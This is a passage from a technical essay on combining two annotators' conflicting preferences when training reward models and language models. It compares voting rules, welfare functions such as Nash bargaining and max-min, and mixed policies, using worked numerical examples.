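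For example, suppose S prefers short answers and L prefers long ones, but both prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the dataset tend to be longer. The chosen answer will then be the longer one in most of the pairs they agree on. If length is easier for the reward model to detect than accuracy, it may learn that longer is better and favor the longer answer in the contested pairs too. L would get the long answers, even though the developers discarded every label in which L chose the longer answer and S disagreed.

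The method also discards a lot of data, which may be why it did worst in the toxicity experiments by Ali and colleagues.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

When both annotators prefer one response to another, training ranks it higher if each response's score can be set independently, but not always if responses share parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) contains the proof for linear rewards mentioned earlier. Its example has two groups of unequal size, so this failure can occur with only two annotators if one gives more of the labels.

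Each response has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the reward is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The heavier annotator's utility is x₁ + x₂, and the lighter annotator's is −x₁. The main responses are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The heavier annotator ranks them a, b, c, and the lighter one ranks them c, b, a. If the heavier annotator gives two thirds of the labels, the labels for each pair split 67–33, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. The reward spaces these three responses evenly only if θ₂ = 0, so the fitted reward is about 0.47 · x₁.

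Adding a near-copy of each response barely changes the fit. If the copy of c is at (−0.01, 0.02), both annotators gain 0.01 from it and so prefer it to c. But the reward model ranks the copy below c because its x₁ is slightly lower. This mistake does little harm here because the two responses are almost identical. (These coordinates correct a sign error in the paper.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. Disagreement creates this limit because it makes large score gaps increase the loss. Within the limit, frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on the weights. A pair of near-copies has little influence, even if everyone agrees about it.

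With equal weights, this construction no longer works. If the annotators' two utilities are the only features, a unanimous preference is in fact safe. Giving either utility a negative weight would worsen the fit on the pairs they agree about without improving it on the others, so the best fit never does so. One irrelevant feature is enough to bring the problem back. Take the second bread example and add a revised version of each answer that both annotators like slightly better:

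| | S's utility | L's utility | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, draft | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Short, revised | 4.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Medium, draft | 1 | 1 | No |
| Medium, revised | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Long, draft | 0 | 4 | No |
| Long, revised | 0.1 | 4.1 | Yes |

Neither annotator cares about bullet points, and both always pick the answer they like better. If the reward is linear in these three features and the data include every pair, the best fit gives each annotator's utility a weight of about 0.03 and bullet points a weight of about 0.22. The revised short answer then scores about 0.2 below its draft, although both annotators prefer the revision. Because S and L disagree strongly about length, training gives little weight to either one's utility, and bullet points become the best predictor for the pairs on which they agree.

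More flexible reward models don't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width greater than one and suitably bounded parameters. Both proofs again use two annotators of unequal weight. The examples grow as the models become more flexible. For polynomials, they contain 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10, all chosen to cause the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that unanimity can also fail for transformers with a fixed architecture, the kind of network behind language models. These are worst-case results, so the failure may be rare in practice.

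In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from responses that the model's features don't distinguish, and the second from pooled preferences that no single set of scores can fit, such as the cycle above. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more of these conflicts. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But extra features can't raise the lowest loss that an unrestricted model could reach, because the model can always ignore them. The intermediate optimum must therefore come from restrictions on the model or from how it was trained.

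### Restoring unanimity

Changing the comparisons can help more than changing the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length. If the lengths vary, unanimity can still fail with two annotators, despite the even coverage. Developers can easily rescale every difference to the same length, but covering every direction evenly may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, and real reward models have thousands of features.

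Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter, so their results also apply to a single AI judge that compares answers by two principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If an answer is both less helpful and more harmful than another, a reward model should never score it higher.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills each later place in the same way. A computer can do this efficiently for a fixed list of responses, but the rule isn't a loss function that developers could use in ordinary reward training. It also ranks responses by majority whenever a linear reward can do so, so with two annotators of unequal weight it returns the heavier annotator's ranking.

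Two simpler rules, Kemeny's rule and training on majority verdicts, also respect unanimity when there are only two annotators and both have linear utilities. Ge and colleagues show that, with linear rewards, both rules can violate it in general. Under Kemeny's rule with two annotators, at least one annotator's ranking is always optimal, and any ranking that reverses an agreed pair does worse. Training on majority verdicts uses only the agreed pairs if the weights are equal, and the heavier annotator's whole ranking if they are not. A linear reward can fit either set of comparisons perfectly. But equal weights leave the contested pairs undecided, and unequal weights give the lighter annotator no say.

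### Losses that imitate other voting rules

Developers can also change the voting rule by replacing the logistic loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses that imitate Kemeny's and Copeland's rules and still work with ordinary gradient-based training.

Their Kemeny loss for a label is σ(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes a count of the labels that the model gets wrong. Suppose a share w of the labels on a contested pair favours a over b, and let g be a's score minus b's. The average loss is then

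(1 − w) + (2w − 1) · σ(−g/τ).

With equal weights this is always ½, so the contested pair has no effect on training. If w is 0.51, the loss keeps falling as a's lead grows, so a slim majority can produce an arbitrarily large gap. The logistic loss would instead be lowest at a gap of 0.04. Kemeny's rule also leaves contested pairs undecided when two voters have equal weight, and otherwise decides them all in favor of the voter with more weight.

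The Copeland loss includes a small penalty on large score gaps. For a single pair on which annotators split evenly, the loss is lowest only when the two scores are equal, so it pulls the scores together as the logistic loss does. If there is any majority, however small, the best gap grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

An and colleagues tested these losses on synthetic preferences over five to nine alternatives, whose scores could each vary independently. The new losses matched their voting rules more closely than the logistic loss did, but the Copeland loss was sensitive when alternatives were nearly tied. Two equally weighted annotators tie on every pair they disagree about, so this weakness matters more for them than for a large group. An and colleagues also list both Kemeny's rule for linear rewards and majority-based rules as respecting unanimity, but Ge and colleagues proved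 a general result that contradicts this.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that requirements built into training as soft penalties can fail unnoticed, and suggest auditing trained models against conditions such as unanimity. For two annotators, developers could set aside some pairs on which both agree and count how many the trained reward model ranks the opposite way.

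## What target follows if the strength of each preference is known?

With a separate reward model for each annotator, developers can estimate how strongly that person prefers one response to another, which voting rules ignore. The conflict remains because the two rewards are in different units, and the annotators' comparisons don't provide a way to convert one into the other. Economists have proposed several formulas for combining the rewards, and these can lead to very different models for the same two annotators.

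### The unit of a fitted reward

As with a single annotator, comparisons leave the zero point of each reward open. They leave the scale open too. Suppose an annotator with utilities u picks a over b with probability

σ((u(a) − u(b))/T),

where the temperature T measures how noisy the choices are. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every difference in utility. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) works out, a pair that the annotator used to get right 90% of the time then comes out right only 75% of the time. The labels therefore reveal only the ratio u/T. Dong and colleagues set T to one for simplicity, as is common. With one annotator this does no harm, because a different β makes up for it. With two, each reward comes in units of that person's own choice noise.

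Noise in people's choices can change which response has the highest average reward. In the earlier example by Shirali and colleagues, the two types have rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4), so response 2 ranks first on average. Suppose the second type's preferences stay the same but their choices become twice as noisy. Their fitted rewards halve, the averages become 3.75, 2.75 and 3, and response 2 drops from first place to last.

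Some economists defend using choice noise as a common unit. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring utility in just noticeable differences, the smallest improvements that a person reliably detects. Argenziano and Gilboa revive the idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018). Psychologists typically count a difference as noticeable if a person detects it 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1, for every annotator. Adding two annotators' fitted rewards therefore amounts to adding their counts of noticeable differences.

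Argenziano and Gilboa derive this sum from the condition that society strictly prefers a change affecting only one person exactly when that person does. The condition suits goods that people consume separately. But a single language model gives both annotators the same response, so few changes affect only one of them. The unit also gives annotators less influence when they rush, because their choices become noisier, even if the answers matter just as much to them.

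*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) calls two people's utilities comparable if there is some change to the outcome, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, such that t units of it always raise both utilities by t. Money can be the unit if an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else happens. For the bread question, the unit could be waiting time, and developers could ask how many extra seconds each annotator would wait to get the answer they prefer. But a second may matter more to a busy person than to an idle one, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their units measure anyone's actual well-being.

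*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that any comparison of preference strength between annotators needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't provide. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) avoids the comparison by adapting voting rules.

### Three responses and four rules

Suppose the fitted rewards for three responses are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator S | 10 | 6 | 0 |
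| Annotator L | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

Both annotators get zero if they don't reach an agreement, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The model may mix its answers, in which case each annotator's utility is the average over the mix. This example omits the penalty for diverging from the reference policy to keep the arithmetic simple. The last two columns of the next table multiply L's reward by 10 or 20.

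| Rule | What it maximises | As given | L × 10 | L × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u_S + u_L | A | B | C |
| Max-min | The smaller of u_S and u_L | 31% B, 69% C | 47% A, 53% B | 71% A, 29% B |
| Nash | u_S · u_L | B | B | B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The fraction of their best possible utility that both get | 13% A, 87% B | 13% A, 87% B | 13% A, 87% B |
| Pooled labels | Fit to all labels | A first | A first | A first |

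As the factor multiplying L's units grows, the sum moves towards L's favourite, switching from A to B when the factor passes 2.67 and from B to C when it passes 12. Max-min moves the other way, because a larger factor makes L look better off relative to S. In the original units, L gets 1.85 under max-min with the units as given, but only 0.44 when the factor is 20.

In the last row, a reward model trains on equal numbers of noisy labels from S and L. The Borda counts, excluding self-comparisons, are 0.57 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.38 for C. Converting L's units afterwards doesn't change the labels, so A stays first. If L actually became ten times as consistent, B would come first by a small margin.

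### Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

The weighted sum is w_S·u_S + w_L·u_L. Its best-known justification is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to motivate a single reward that adds up users' utilities. The theorem assumes that each annotator ranks lotteries over responses by expected utility, that the target does too, and that the target ranks two lotteries equally whenever both annotators do. The target must then be a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities, plus a constant.

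The proof for two annotators is short. If two lotteries give S the same expected utility and also give L the same expected utility, the target values them equally. The target's value W is therefore a function of the two expected utilities, u_S and u_L. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, u_S, u_L and W are each the average of their values for those lotteries. If the coin is biased, the averages are weighted by its probabilities. A function that behaves this way for every mixture is a weighted sum of u_S and u_L plus a constant.

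*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum. In the example, B has the highest sum whenever one unit of L's reward counts as much as 2.67 to 12 units of S's. Harsanyi's conditions therefore allow A, B or C, depending on the weights. *The Sign Estimator* adds the requirement that the target treat users symmetrically, but equal weights mean little unless the users' utilities are measured in a common unit.

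Relative utilitarianism sets the weights without an outside unit. It rescales each annotator's utilities to run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, then adds them. In the example this gives 1 for A, 1.35 for B and 1 for C, so B wins whatever units L uses. But the result depends on which bad responses are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a response that nobody would ever choose, with a utility of 0 for S and −10 for L. L's rescaled utilities for the three original responses then lie between 0.83 and 1. The totals become 1.83 for A, 1.56 for B and 1 for C, so A wins.

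Harsanyi's theorem is also difficult to apply to fitted rewards because its utilities describe how people choose between gambles, which can't be inferred from pairwise labels. Developers would have to ask annotators about gambles directly. If the rewards in the table are also right for gambles, S is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, while L is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of A.

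The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when people's probabilities differ. Suppose L likes a medical answer because L thinks its advice will probably work, while S thinks it probably won't. Their rewards then mix values with beliefs, and Harsanyi's argument does not justify adding them.

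The main objection to using the sum is that it ignores how the benefit is divided between the annotators. In the example, A has the higher sum, although it gives S the most S can get and L nothing. S's gain of 4 outweighs L's loss of 1.5, even though that loss is three quarters of the most L can get.

### The max-min rule

The max-min rule maximises the smaller of the two utilities, or, in its bargaining version, the smaller gain over the disagreement point:

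maximise min(u_S − d_S, u_L − d_L).

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) summarises the defence by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a policy from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls argues that nobody could rationally accept being the worst-off person unless the worst-off would fare even worse under every other policy. He meant this argument for the basic institutions of a society and for goods that any rational person wants, which are very different from the style of a chatbot's answers.

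The rule also follows from axioms in bargaining theory. It treats the parties symmetrically, never chooses an outcome that both could improve on, and never leaves either party worse off when new options become available. The theorem behind this assumes that the parties can discard utility. However, the outcome the rule chooses depends on the units used to measure each party's utility.

Max-min can result in a large loss for one annotator in exchange for a small gain for the other. Moving from B to the max-min target raises L's utility from 1.5 to 1.85 and lowers S's from 6 to 1.85. Chen and Hooker raise the same objection to giving the neediest absolute priority in practical planning, and propose limiting that priority with a threshold.

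The rule also depends on the zero point of each annotator's rewards, which comparisons don't determine. If developers add 5 to all of L's rewards, L's choices remain the same, but the target changes from 31% B and 69% C to 9% A and 91% B. Subtracting each annotator's utility at the disagreement point removes this dependence, but not the dependence on scale.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains,

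(u_S − d_S) · (u_L − d_L).

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists the four axioms that single it out:

- *Efficiency:* the outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- *Symmetry:* if the options treat the parties alike, so does the solution.
- *Invariance:* changing the zero point or unit of either party's utility doesn't change the outcome.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* if some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available, it remains the choice. (This is a different condition from Arrow's, which has the same name.)

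In the example, the axioms require B. Invariance permits dividing S's utilities by 6 and L's by 1.5, so A becomes (1.67, 0), B becomes (1, 1) and C becomes (0, 1.33). No response then gives a total above 2. If every pair of non-negative utilities with a total of at most 2 were available, the parties would be in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). By independence, B is still the choice when only the actual responses are available.

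Chen and Hooker report that Harsanyi, Rubinstein and others have shown that certain rational bargaining procedures lead to Nash's solution. In one procedure, the parties take turns making offers and lose something with each delay. But annotators don't bargain when they label responses, so for training the axioms matter more than the procedures.

Chen and Hooker object mainly to invariance. They think fairness requires comparing how badly off the two people are, and an outcome that can't depend on anyone's units can't depend on that comparison. Nash's solution would be the same even if the developers had good evidence that L's 1.5 means a life-saving improvement and S's 6 a mild convenience.

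Nash's rule can also favour people who are hard to satisfy. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two people divide a pie. One person's utility is their share x, and the other's is the square root of their share, so a small piece gives them much of the benefit. The product x·√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3, which leaves the easily satisfied person with a third of the pie.

The sum, Nash's product and max-min belong to one family of welfare functions, whose parameter α sets how much priority the worse-off person gets. Chen and Hooker explain α through an exchange rate. When u_S is greater than u_L, a one-unit gain for L outweighs any loss for S smaller than (u_S/u_L)^α. At B, u_S/u_L is 6/1.5 = 4, so the rate is 1 for the sum (α = 0) and 4 for Nash (α = 1). It grows without limit as the rule approaches max-min. In the example, any α between about 0.71 and 1.79 gives B. Chen and Hooker object that α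 has no meaning outside the formula, so it's hard to say which value is right.

Maximising Nash's product is the same as maximising log u_S + log u_L, a sum whose unit is a proportional gain. Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who rank lotteries by expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and Nash's product are all sums of comparable utilities, with different common units. If the set of preferences is rich enough, every sum with a common unit takes one of these three forms or a combination of them. On this view, someone who prefers Nash's product to the plain sum has also chosen a unit.

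### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each annotator could get if only that person's wishes counted, provided the other still gets at least the disagreement utility. In the example this ideal point is (10, 2). The rule then gives both annotators the same fraction t of the way from the disagreement point to their ideal, and makes t as large as possible:

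u_i = d_i + t · (b_i − d_i) for both annotators,

where b_i is annotator i's ideal. The target of 13% A and 87% B gives S 6.5 out of 10 and L 1.3 out of 2, which is 65% each.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that new options leave neither party worse off if they don't raise either party's ideal. Nash's solution violates this axiom. If a response D with utilities (9, 1.2) is added, Nash's target moves from B to D, and L's utility falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky target becomes 33% D and 67% B, which raises S's utility from 6.5 to 7 and L's from 1.3 to 1.4. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) notes that the axioms pick out a unique solution for two parties. With three or more, the rule satisfies only some of them.

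The objection is that the rule gives up independence. C has no probability in the target, but if developers remove it from the list, L's ideal drops from 2 to 1.5, which raises the probability of A in the target from 13% to 29%. Nash's solution stays at B in both cases. With language models, each annotator's ideal depends on the best response anyone has thought to sample for them, so a long search on behalf of one annotator could shift the target in that person's favour.

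### The reference policy as a disagreement point

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions don't require comparing units of reward between people, but they do need a disagreement point. In training, the obvious candidate is the reference policy, since everyone keeps that model if there is no fine-tuning. Each coordinate d_i of the disagreement point is then annotator i's expected reward under that policy.

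Using the reference policy as the disagreement point favours the annotator whose preferences it already fits better. Suppose the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The disagreement point is then (8.6, 0.35), and both bargaining solutions are 71% A and 29% B, which gives L only 0.44. If A and C swap probabilities in the reference policy while the annotators' preferences stay the same, the disagreement point becomes (1.6, 1.75). Both solutions are then 38% B and 62% C, and S gets 2.3 instead of 8.8.

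*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) makes the general point that a party with a better fallback has a stronger bargaining position. Chen and Hooker add that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even if the bargaining is rational. The reference policy reflects its training text and the people who wrote its example answers. Neither annotator agreed to that policy, so there is no obvious reason to protect its leanings.

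Developers could use a different fallback, such as a refusal to answer or each annotator's least-liked response. A refusal treats the annotators alike only if both dislike it, and on a risky question one of them might not. The choice of fallback is easy to overlook in methods that apply Nash bargaining to each training step. *Expert Merging* describes one in which disagreement leaves the parameters unchanged for that step. The fallback is then the current model, which changes during training.

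### Is the weighted sum the only well-defined target?

Shirali and colleagues argue that only an affine combination of rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, gives a well-defined target for a single policy. Their argument starts from the free zero points. Suppose a formula f turns the two rewards for a response into one score. Adding c_S to all of S's rewards and c_L to all of L's changes none of the predicted labels, so it shouldn't change the tuned policy either. That policy depends on differences between scores. The added constants must therefore raise the score of every response by the same amount:

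f(r + c) − f(r) depends only on c.

Under mild conditions, such as continuity, only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. Shirali and colleagues state this theorem for rankings, but an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, also keeps the ranking. The sum itself therefore follows only if the policy must stay the same. They conclude that this rules out max-min and Nash welfare, and take the plain average as the natural choice.

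The argument covers only formulas that compute a response's score from the rewards for that response alone. Shirali and colleagues say in a footnote that it therefore doesn't cover the Borda count, which also uses the rewards of other responses. For the same reason, it doesn't cover max-min or Nash's product if they use gains over the reference policy. Adding a constant to all of L's rewards raises L's expected reward under the reference policy by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of the gain. The theorem is still an objection to the simplest versions, which use the fitted rewards without adjustment.

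It also treats the noise in each annotator's choices as known. If developers don't know how S's choice noise compares with L's, the same standard rules out the average. In the example, a weighted sum puts A above C when 10w_S is greater than 2w_L. As long as both weights are positive, multiplying L's rewards by a large enough factor reverses this order without changing L's preferences. The order cannot be reversed this way only if one weight is zero, which makes the other annotator a dictator.

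Developers who use the average therefore accept choice noise as the common unit, while those who use a bargaining solution accept a disagreement point. The theorem relies on the first assumption, so it can't be used to choose between the two.

### Training on the sum

Developers can combine the separate rewards into a weighted sum and tune the policy to maximise it as usual. If every type of annotator labels every pair, the method of Shirali and colleagues finds the optimal policy for the average reward without reward models. Its loss uses only the pairs on which all types of annotator agree.

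A short calculation shows why this works for two noisy annotators. Let x and y be their reward differences between responses a and b. Both pick a with probability σ(x)σ(y), and both pick b with probability σ(−x)σ(−y). The ratio of the two is e^(x + y), so the log odds among the agreed labels equal the sum of the reward differences. For A against B in the example this is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, exactly the gap between their totals. (Annotators who never waver give no such information, because they never agree on a contested pair.)

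This method would waste about four fifths of the pairs, because S and L agree about A and B only 19% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the rest and still find the right policy. For developers who want to use all the data, they recommend training a reward model for each type of annotator, even though this takes more work.

### Max-min training

Chakraborty and colleagues trained language models with the max-min rule. Their method first fits one reward model per group. It then repeatedly estimates which group has the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The updates use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The printed algorithm compares the groups' rewards directly, so the result depends on each reward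 model's zero point and scale.

The next table compares the win rates of the max-min and single-reward models, again measured against the untuned model with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell lists the win rate for the group that was larger in the unbalanced runs, followed by the rate for the smaller group.

| Conflict | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary or PhD level | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
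| Concise or thorough | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 runs, max-min raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points. But the paper describes an even split of users for learning the separate rewards, so the 1:1 runs are probably the fairer comparison. Compared with those, the smaller group gained 2 to 8 points and the larger group 1 to 2. As before, the individual figures are weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

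Max-min beat the balanced single reward for both groups in all three conflicts. Two separate reward models may have given a clearer training signal than one model fitted to contradictory labels. This explanation is more likely than a simple transfer of benefits from one group to the other, which should have left one group worse off. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test a plain sum of the two separate rewards, which might have done as well.

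Max-min training also depends heavily on the reward model of whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that it performs poorly when that group is a minority. A small group supplies few labels, so max-min training may follow the least reliable reward model. They instead let the groups' reward models share what the groups' preferences have in common, and report win rates up to 20% higher than with max-min training on separate models.

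Developers could turn the same loop into Kalai–Smorodinsky training for two annotators. They would first tune a separate policy for each annotator to estimate the ideal point, which combines each annotator's largest possible gain over the fallback. They would then divide each annotator's actual gain by that maximum and always help the one with the smaller fraction. This would remove the dependence on units but require two extra training runs.

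### Nash-type and other objectives

Nash's product is also simple to turn into a training procedure. Its logarithm is log(u_S − d_S) + log(u_L − d_L), so a small change in the policy is worth

(change in u_S)/(u_S − d_S) + (change in u_L)/(u_L − d_L).

Developers can maximise a weighted sum and keep resetting each weight to one divided by that annotator's current gain. At B, this makes L's weight four times S's. If the annotators represent groups of unequal size, each gain in the product can be raised to an exponent that reflects the group's size. If S stands for a group with 90% of the weight and L for one with 10%, the target is 75% A and 25% B, whereas a weighted sum with those fixed weights gives only A.

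*GTAlign* (2025) uses a related objective, √(U·L), but for the welfare of a user and the language model rather than two people. It uses the product because the result is zero if either side gets nothing. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) aims for a similar balance between criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It replaces each reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is a reference score, and adds the results. Raising a reward that is already far above r₀ adds almost nothing, so a very high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. In the example, if r₀ is each annotator's average reward over A, B and C, then B ranks first with −0.95, followed by A with −1.45 and C with −5.70. Ordinary training can use this target because it gives each response one score, but the score still depends on the annotators' units.

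Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. One was Nash-MTL, which applies Nash bargaining to each training step. With the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, every method that learned anything improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this effect, while Nash-MTL and most others improved all three. The result suggests that the model can matter as much as the formula, although the study combined three criteria rather than the preferences of different people.

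Lu and Jiang explain this with a general law for small training steps. An objective improves if its reward tends to be high when the combined score is high among the model's current answers (positive covariance), and otherwise it gets worse. For a model that writes A, B and C equally often, the covariance with the plain sum is 13.7 for S and −2.5 for L, so L gets worse from the first step. Their method raises the weight of any objective whose covariance falls too low. With this method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9, and ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%.

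Two studies adjust the weights of groups whose data stay on separate machines. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared weights that adapt during training with taking the minimum, average or maximum of the groups' rewards. The adaptive weights often reached a fairness score of 0.99 out of 1 and gave the worst-off group better results than averaging did. *APPA* (2026) gives more weight to groups with a poor record so far, and reports a better balance between fairness and overall alignment than fixed formulas or strict max-min. Its fairness score is 1 when all groups get the same reward, even if that reward is low. The max-min target in the example would therefore score 1, since each annotator gets 1.85, and B would score lower, since the annotators get 6 and 1.5.

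With human raters, the choice of welfare function has so far made little measurable difference. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had small groups of people in Britain write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 16 candidate statements of common ground for each group. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and a welfare function was used to select one based on those predictions. Bakker and colleagues assumed that the predicted scores were comparable between people and tried the average, Nash's product and max-min as welfare functions. They found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest rating in the group.

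The candidates in this test were all attempts at consensus, so the same statement may often have won under every formula. In the three-response example, the formulas disagree because A and C each leave one annotator with nothing. A test with opposed annotators and responses like A and C would be more informative, especially if it compared max-min with a plain sum of the same two reward models.

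## Should the model settle on one answer or alternate between two?

Some of the bargaining targets in the last section were mixtures, such as 31% B and 69% C. A policy is a probability distribution, so a single model can sometimes give S's preferred answer and sometimes L's. Whether it should depends largely on how S and L feel about a gamble compared with a compromise. Training methods differ in which of the two they produce.

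### Two ways to average

The simplest way to alternate is random dictatorship, which draws one annotator by lot and follows that annotator's preference. Developers can tune one policy for each annotator, π_S and π_L, and draw the policy that answers. If S has weight w, the combined policy is the arithmetic mean

π(y) = w · π_S(y) + (1 − w) · π_L(y).

Averaging the two rewards before tuning produces a different mean of the same two policies. The best policy for the averaged reward is

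π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((w·u_S(y) + (1 − w)·u_L(y))/β)

= [π₀(y) · exp(u_S(y)/β)]^w · [π₀(y) · exp(u_L(y)/β)]^(1−w)

∝ π_S(y)^w · π_L(y)^(1−w).

This is the geometric mean of the two policies, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

The next table gives the probability of a medium answer in the two bread examples, with equal weights and a uniform reference policy. S's utilities for short, medium and long answers are 0, −1 and −4 in the first example and 4, 1 and 0 in the second. In each example, L has the same utilities in reverse order.

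| Target | First example, β = 1 | First example, β = 0.1 | Second example, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged rewards | 0.576 | 0.9999 | 0.155 |
| Pooled labels | 0.440 | 0.978 | 0.242 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.265 | 0.00005 | 0.047 |

In the first example, averaging the rewards favours the medium answer even more than pooling the labels does. L's utility gap of 3 between medium and short counts in full in the averaged rewards, but in the labels it only makes L choose medium over short 95% of the time. Random dictatorship gives the medium answer the same probability as each annotator's own policy does. When the annotators are mirror images, the geometric mean of their policies gives it at least that probability. Before rescaling, the geometric mean equals the arithmetic mean for the medium answer and is smaller for the other two, so rescaling can only raise the medium answer's share.

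A response needs support from both annotators to get a high probability under the geometric mean, but only from one under the arithmetic mean. Suppose π_S writes a response half the time and π_L writes it once in 10,000 answers. The arithmetic mean gives it a probability of 25%, while the geometric mean gives it 0.7% before rescaling. Averaging the rewards therefore comes close to giving each annotator a veto, which may be desirable if L considers the response dangerous but not if L merely finds it dull.

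The geometric mean does better on the training objective. As shown earlier, a policy π falls short of an annotator's optimum by β · KL(π ‖ π_u), and the geometric mean minimises the weighted average of these two gaps. In the first example at β = 1, the gap for each annotator is 0.78 under averaged rewards and 0.97 under random dictatorship. The arithmetic mean minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_u ‖ π). Ideal imitation training on answers sampled from both policies also produces the arithmetic mean, so developers can put the whole mixture into one model.

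The system should pick an annotator at random once per response or once per conversation. If it picked one for every word, a response could begin as S's two-sentence answer and end as part of L's essay.

Random dictatorship never compares the annotators' units, because L's rewards affect only π_L, but it does require a record of who gave which label. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that rank six options. In one, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. The other has ten equal groups, none of which ranks f first. Both populations produce the same 60–40 split on every pair. Random dictatorship would choose f 40% of the time in the first population and never in the second, so a method that has only the pooled shares cannot implement it.

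### A game between two policies

Maximal lotteries offer a way to choose a distribution from pooled preferences alone. Write M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a) for the margin by which a beats b. A lottery p over responses is maximal if

Σ p(a) · q(b) · M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every lottery q, summing over all a and b.

There is always a distribution p over responses such that a response drawn from p wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against responses drawn from any other distribution. Such a distribution, or lottery, is an equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each choose a distribution, a response is drawn from each, and the player whose response wins the comparison scores a point.

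Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this game into a way of training language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which differs from Nash's bargaining solution. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of training approximates maximal lotteries.

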